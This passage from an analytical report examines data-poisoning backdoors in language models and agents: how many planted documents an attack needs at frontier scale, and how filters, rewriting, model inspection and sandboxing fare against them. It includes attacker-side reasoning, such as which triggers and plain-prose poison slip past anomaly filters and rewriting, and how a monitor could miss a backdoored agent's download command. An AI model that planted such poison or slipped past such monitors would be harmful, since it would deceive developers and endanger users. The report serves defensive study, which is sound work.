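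Throwing away some clean text by mistake also does little harm. In the loss formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, removing 0.1% of the tokens raises the data term by less than 0.04%. Ordinary filters already remove far more, including about 95% of the comment pages that Graf and colleagues put through them. The mistakes could still matter if they removed mainly one kind of text, such as computer-security forums or an uncommon dialect.

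Meanwhile, every improvement in recall multiplies the attacker's work. With a filter of recall R added to the pipeline, the number of documents to publish becomes

n = k / (p(1 − R))

An attacker facing a filter that catches 90% of the poison must plant ten times as many documents, or a hundred times as many if the filter catches 99%. At a survival rate of 0.13%, that means attempting 1.9 million or 19 million comments instead of 190,000. The sites involved are also more likely to notice activity on that scale.

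Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first. The developer can then inspect the data, train and inspect the model, and use what it learns to re-examine the data. Even a weak filter is useful. If it caught 60% of the 250 documents, one in every 100,000 flagged documents would be poisoned. A reviewer reading flagged documents at random would have an even chance of coming across at least one after about 69,000 documents, which would take some 1,150 hours at a minute each. If the reviewer recognised it as poisoned, the developer could search the entire corpus for others like it.

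This advantage has limits. The reviewer has to recognise the document as poison, which is easy with gibberish and much harder with a plausible technical note. An attacker can test planted text against any published filter, and open projects usually publish theirs. If the developer discovers the poison only after training, removing it properly may require retraining from scratch. Once a developer releases a model's parameters, it can't recall the copies.

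So the claim that attacks take little compute and defences take a lot is wrong. The attacker's remaining advantage is being the only one who knows the trigger and the target behaviour. The available defences differ mainly in how much of that knowledge they require.

### Rules about where text comes from

Provenance rules are based on a document's source, so they work even when no one knows what the poison looks like. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extraction or filtering them separately from the main text. They also suggest giving less weight to pages that anyone can post on, and comparing successive copies of a page to flag new comments. They did not test any of these measures. Removing all comments would necessarily block poisoning through comments, but it would also discard the genuine ones.

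A stricter rule, such as accepting only well-known sources, would exclude much more data, because Common Crawl supplies 97% of the available documents in Dolma 3. There is also no trusted version of the web to compare it with. Carlini and colleagues raise the possibility of accepting a claim or caption only if it appears on many different sites. The attacker would then have to control more sites, but the developer would lose most of the unusual or new material.

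Websites can lower the share of attempts that succeed. WordPress, a popular publishing system, runs 85% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues counted. Changing its default settings to require an account or limit how fast people can post would affect most of the comment sections in their sample.

### Filters that examine the text

Deduplication did nothing in the tests by Graf and colleagues because it compared whole documents, and each planted comment was on a different page. It would probably also do little against the poison designed by Hu and colleagues, who varied their documents across 10,000 topics and 50 writing styles so that few would closely resemble each other.

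Rewriting has the clearest measurements of any defence, though developers use it to improve messy web text, not to remove poison. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed the filters, then had a language model paraphrase each page one paragraph at a time.

| Planted material | What had to survive | Survival after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
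| Repetition of the prompt | The repeated wording | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Claims that one brand is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

If a developer trained only on rewritten text, planting the gibberish backdoor would take about 80 times as many attempts, while an attack on brand preferences would take only about 50% more, because rewriting removes odd strings but keeps meaning. In the third row, 70% of the harmful answers survived even though few of the triggers did. The rewritten documents would therefore mostly teach the model to give harmful answers without a trigger, which the developer would be more likely to notice. Rewriting also takes much more compute than classification, since a language model has to regenerate the whole corpus.

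Anomaly filters, which look for statistically unusual text, should have the same weakness. Random tokens stand out, but Hu and colleagues argue that the documents that state a rule in ordinary prose leave such filters very little to detect, particularly when the trigger is an ordinary file path. However, every poisoned document in their study also had to contain the attacker's command, with the same web address in it. A developer could count how often an unfamiliar address appears in commands that download and run a program, and examine the addresses that occur on many unrelated pages. Legitimate installation instructions would produce false alarms, and nobody appears to have tested how many.

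Searching the data for triggers can't rule out a backdoor. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained models to give a secret response to a secret prompt when neither appeared in the corpus.

### Looking for the backdoor in the model

Ordinary testing did not reveal the backdoors in the agents that Hu and colleagues trained. Guessing the trigger isn't practical either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 triggers of just three tokens.

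A developer who also has the training data can shorten the list by testing only strings that look suspicious there, but each string still takes many attempts to test. The 4-billion-parameter agent with the rare-string trigger produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5% of prompts. Testing the correct trigger on 30 such prompts, with 32 attempts each, would give a developer about a 96% chance of seeing the command at least once. That is 960 attempts for each candidate, or nearly a billion for a list of a million. The developer would also have to run these tests after fine-tuning, because many of the backdoors didn't show up until then.

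Inspecting the training data can also reveal a backdoor that nobody planted on purpose, like the one Huang, Erfani and colleagues found in a set of captioned images in 2025.

A developer who finds the target behaviour can train the model against it directly, even if the trigger stays unknown. But Souly and colleagues leave both data filtering and backdoor detection to future work, so no one has measured how well either would work against their 250 documents.

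### Limits on what an agent may do

A developer can also accept that some poison will get through, and then restrict what the finished agent can do. Hu and colleagues consider this the more practical defence for agents, and recommend running them in a sandbox (a closed-off environment), giving them only the permissions a task requires, and having a person or a classifier approve risky commands. An agent backdoor has to end in an action, so these measures work regardless of the trigger or the number of poisoned documents. Their cost depends on how much people use the agent, not on the size of the training corpus.

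Hu and colleagues did not test these measures against their own backdoors, so their effect can only be estimated. With the ordinary trigger, their largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. A monitor that blocked 99% of those commands would still let one in a hundred through, and an agent with many users could issue a hundred quickly. As with data filters, the misses might not be independent. The command is always much the same, so a monitor that detects it once should nearly always detect it, while one that classifies it as a normal installation step may never block it. A sandbox is safer in this respect because it doesn't have to detect the command, only keep whatever the command downloads from reaching anything valuable.

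These limits do not protect against poison that changes only what a model writes. An agent without permission to install software can still recommend the attacker's product, and an insecure line of code does damage once a programmer accepts it.

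## How far can the result be extended to frontier training runs?

The largest model in the constant-count experiments was trained with roughly 1/25,000 to 1/50,000 of the compute estimated for the largest known training runs. If the number of poisoned documents needed for a simple backdoor follows a power law, the existing results are consistent with at most about 830 documents in a corpus of 36 trillion tokens. Other curves fit the same results and are consistent with more than 20,000. Neither figure applies to a backdoor that must survive a commercial model's post-training.

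### The size of the gap

By the 6ND rule, the 13-billion-parameter run of Souly and colleagues took

6 × (13 × 10^9) × (260 × 10^9) ≈ 2 × 10^22

arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training runs, puts the largest known run at about 5 × 10^26. The model was Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. Epoch's summary still named Grok 4 in September 2026, a year after the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cited the same run as the largest. Since Epoch also finds that the compute used for frontier language models (the most advanced of their time) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, the record has probably lasted because companies disclose so little.

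A newer, second-hand figure comes from *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026), which cites a New York Times calculation of nearly 10^27 operations for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship. That is almost 50,000 times the figure for the 13-billion-parameter run. All such numbers are rough. Epoch AI labels its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 "speculative" and gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

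For poisoning, the amount of clean data matters more than compute, and the gap in data is much smaller than the gap in compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6N × 20N = 120N² operations. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations would then have about 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens, both about 160 times as many as in the 13-billion-parameter run. The published experiments cover a 43-fold range of data, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. On a logarithmic scale, the untested range from 260 billion to 41 trillion tokens is about a third longer. It would be shorter if much of Grok 4's compute went into reinforcement learning.

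### The formulas fitted to fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to three of their experiments. For the language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo, solving the formula for the number of poisoned examples β gives

β = ln( ln(n/2) / ln(1/ASR) ) / ln(1/0.9)

where n is again the size of the training set. For an ASR of 80%, β is about 32 at 1,000 examples and 37 at 100,000.

In the experiment itself, the ASR passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The formula therefore gives the wrong level, even though the researchers report an average error of less than one percentage point. They do not explain the mismatch. The Pythia formula has a similar problem. It is

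ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

and reaches 80% at a β of about 3. Three single passages could not have been enough, so β probably counts something larger, such as fully poisoned batches, of which the Pythia models needed about four.

The slow growth is also less certain than the formulas suggest. The search program could use only addition, multiplication, division, powers and logarithms, and the researchers chose the simplest accurate formula that included ASR, β and n. A weak dependence on n could therefore appear because they required the formula to include n, although the Pythia formula leaves it out. They also warn that many other functions fit equally well. The table shows why this matters by taking three curves that agree at 1,000 and 100,000 examples and extending them, in the last column, to 15 billion, about the number of documents in a large web corpus.

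| Form of growth | 1,000 examples | 10,000 | 100,000 | 15 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double logarithm (the fitted formula) | 32 | 35 | 37 | 44 |
| Power law | 32 | 34 | 37 | 55 |
| Constant plus a share of n | 32 | 32 | 37 | about 800,000 |

At 10,000 examples the curves differ by at most three poisoned examples. The researchers tested poisoned-example counts in steps of ten, with two or three runs at each count, so they could not have told the curves apart. A fine-tuning formula shouldn't be applied to pretraining anyway, but the pretraining results are ambiguous in the same way.

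### A bound for pretraining

The pretraining experiments allow a rough upper bound. Since 100 documents failed and 250 worked on every corpus, the required number rose by a factor of 2.5 at most between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. If it follows a power law, the exponent is at most

ln(250/100) / ln(260/6) ≈ 0.243

Alibaba reports training its open Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. For a corpus of that size, the bound is

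250 × (36,000/260)^0.243 ≈ 830

documents. This is arithmetic on published thresholds, and nobody has measured it. A different curve gives a different bound. Each curve in the next table starts at 100 documents for 6 billion tokens and reaches 250 at 260 billion, which is the steepest rise the results permit.

| Form of growth | 15 trillion tokens | 36 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of corpus size | about 410 | about 450 |
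| Power law | about 670 | about 830 |
| Constant plus a share of the corpus | about 9,000 | about 21,000 |

The last row describes a backdoor that clean data dilutes so slightly that the effect is barely visible in a small corpus. In a large enough corpus, dilution dominates, and the attacker must poison a constant fraction of the data. The learning curves are evidence against the steepest version of this line, which predicts that the 13-billion-parameter models would need about 35 more poisoned documents after 125 billion tokens than after 65 billion. In both cases, the models began to write gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

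Even 21,000 documents would be 0.0001% of the tokens in a 36-trillion-token corpus. Poisoning 0.1% of that corpus would take about 21 million documents of the same length. The uncertainty about the curve therefore matters a great deal to an attacker, but almost no plausible curve supports the old assumption that the attacker needs a share of around 0.1%.

A developer could narrow the range by planting 1,000 harmless documents of the same design in a 36-trillion-token training corpus. If the backdoor worked, the steepest line would be wrong, and if it failed, either the power-law bound or one of its assumptions would be wrong. Gaperon's 25,600 samples can't distinguish between these possibilities, because every curve in the table predicts success with that many samples at 4 trillion tokens.

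The bound rests on several assumptions:

- The backdoor is the gibberish one, with the same kind of trigger and documents of similar length and variety.
- The documents fall evenly through the run, and someone tests the model before any post-training.
- Model size keeps growing along with the data. The largest corpora in the experiments also went to the largest models, so the exponent includes any help the attacker got from model size, as in the cancellation argument.
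- Growth continues in the same form for another factor of 138.

The third assumption matters most for small models trained on enormous corpora. In the runs that varied the data at a fixed model size, the thresholds are consistent with the number of poisoned documents needed growing as a power of training tokens, with an exponent as high as ln 2.5 / ln 4, or 0.66. If that rate held from 80 billion tokens to 36 trillion, a 2-billion-parameter model could need about 14,000 poisoned documents. The learning curves make such a steep rise unlikely, but the poison counts alone don't rule it out.

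### Why a power law might bend

An exponent measured under one set of training conditions may not hold under another. For example, in their theory of general degradation, Halder and colleagues prove that if the training objective changes smoothly with the poison rate ε around a well-defined clean optimum, the damage should grow as ε². But the exponents they found in their language models were not whole numbers and drifted as training went on.

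The proposed explanation comes from a regression in which a few clean examples are far larger than the rest. The chance that an example exceeds a size t falls as t^(−q), and training caps the influence of very large examples. A high cap preserves more of the signal from the rare, large clean examples but also lets each poisoned example do more harm. The best cap depends on the poison rate, which produces a fractional exponent.

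The exponent relating damage to the poison rate ε takes two values. If the number of samples stays in a fixed ratio to the number of dimensions (roughly, adjustable weights) while the poison becomes rare, the damage scales as ε^(q/(q+2)). If samples become plentiful relative to dimensions before the poison becomes rare, it scales as ε^(2−2/q). With q = 4, the exponents are 0.67 and 1.5, so halving the poison rate cuts the damage by 37% in the first case and 65% in the second. In simulations, the measured exponent moved from one value to the other as the ratio of samples to dimensions changed.

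Backdoors may not behave this way. But frontier developers do change the ratio of data to parameters, and changes of that kind can bend a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

### What frontier runs do differently

Souly and colleagues trained their models from scratch on 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, while Llama 3 70B was trained on more than 200. If clean data erodes a backdoor, longer training should raise the number of poisoned documents needed, and limited model capacity could also raise it. If the frequency threshold that Gu and colleagues found for invented biographies extends to models trained on 15 trillion tokens, a biography would have to appear about 600 times for an 8-billion-parameter model to retain it, and about 50 times for a 70-billion-parameter model. By this very loose estimate, 250 poisoned documents might be too few for the smaller model but more than enough for the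 larger one.

Parameter counts for frontier models come mostly from secondhand reports. According to Palyekar's August 2026 Reuters article, *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports*, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and industry estimates put Anthropic's Mythos 5 at about 8 trillion. Anthropic and OpenAI do not disclose their models' parameter counts.

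Models with parameter counts this large usually have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks called experts and a router sends each token to only a few of them. If an eighth of the parameters were active for each token, a model with 8 trillion parameters would use about as much compute per token as a 1-trillion-parameter model that uses all of its parameters. It is unclear whether N in a formula about poisoning should be the total parameter count or the active one.

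A mixture-of-experts design could raise or lower the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs. If the router sent the trigger to experts that handle little other text, clean training would disturb the association less, and fewer documents might be enough. If it sent different poisoned documents to different experts, each expert would learn from only some of them, and the attacker might need more. Souly and colleagues used dense models, which use every parameter for every token, so their results don't show which effect is more likely.

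Larger batches probably raise the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs, since they sharply weakened backdoors in fine-tuned code models. The Pythia runs used about 2.1 million tokens per batch. With batches eight times as large and the common square-root rule for the learning rate, each document would change the model about a third as much, and an attacker might need 2.8 times as many. Poisoned documents would rarely land in the same batch, so that other effect of batching would hardly matter. A 36-trillion-token run with batches of that size has more than 2 million steps, so there is about a 99% chance that no two of 250 scattered documents share a batch.

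Synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote or rewrote, can make poisoning harder or easier. An attacker on the web can't directly edit text that a developer generates in-house, and rewriting web pages destroys most odd triggers, though it preserves most plain claims. But a developer who generates several versions of each page may multiply a poisoned claim. A model with a planted preference could also pass it on through text it generates to train its successor, much as one image generator passed on a planted logo. The pretraining counts of 100 and 250 come from runs without a rewriting stage, so they don't account for these effects.

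The order of training also differs. A frontier model may finish pretraining on selected high-quality text, which gives poison in earlier web data time to fade but could make poison in the final mixture more effective. Reinforcement learning may then run for far more than the roughly 60 batches Hu and colleagues used, so their experiment is too short to predict whether a backdoor would survive a long run.

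Most of these differences seem more likely to raise the number of poisoned documents needed than to lower it. Greater model size is the main exception, since larger models forget less. Multiplying the effects would be misleading, because developers who change the batch size usually change the learning rate too, and the effects were measured on different backdoors.

### Do attacks get easier with scale?

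Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks "do not become harder as models scale up; instead, they become easier." They reason that attackers have more places to plant text in a larger corpus but still need nearly the same number of documents.

The conclusion holds as long as the number of poisoned documents needed grows more slowly than the opportunities to plant them, even if that number isn't exactly constant. From 260 billion to 36 trillion tokens, the corpus grows 138-fold. The number needed grows 3.3-fold on the power-law bound, so the attacker gains a great deal, but about 85-fold on the steepest line, where the gain nearly disappears.

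The weaker premise is that an attacker's opportunities to insert poisoned documents grow in proportion to the corpus. This holds if the added text comes from the same open sources. If the developer instead adds licensed books, its own synthetic text or repeated passes over existing data, outsiders get few new places to publish, although repetition would still show the model each poisoned document more often. A larger corpus can therefore be easier to poison, but only if the added text comes from sources that outsiders can write to.

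Hu and colleagues, whose larger agents were more vulnerable, also warn that continued scaling may amplify the problem. But all three of their model sizes trained on the same amount of text, so the number of tokens per parameter fell from about 167 to 25 as size rose. Frontier developers normally increase the data along with model size. The main runs also fixed the poison at 0.1% of tokens, which would be 36 billion tokens in a 36-trillion-token corpus.

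*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* is more cautious. It examines complete attacks on agents and sorts evidence by how close it comes to showing real harm. It classes a backdoor that researchers deliberately build and measure as controlled technical evidence, which does not show that any released model contains a backdoor. An attack chain made only of such results remains a constructed scenario. In the evidence it reviewed up to 5 August 2026, the paper reports no publicly documented case of the full sequence it describes, from a hidden implant to destructive action across many systems.

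Experiments with simple backdoors in small models are still relevant to frontier pretraining. They make it a poor default to assume that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, and they give developers reason to take a few hundred or a few thousand planted documents seriously. The objection has more force against claims about finished products. The 6.5% estimate for Wikipedia edits, the 250 documents for gibberish and the 92.7% success rate for the largest agent come from three different set-ups, and the agent experiment used about 500,000 poisoned documents. Combining these figures into one forecast would require assuming that success rates carry over from one experiment to another, which the paper explicitly declines to assume.
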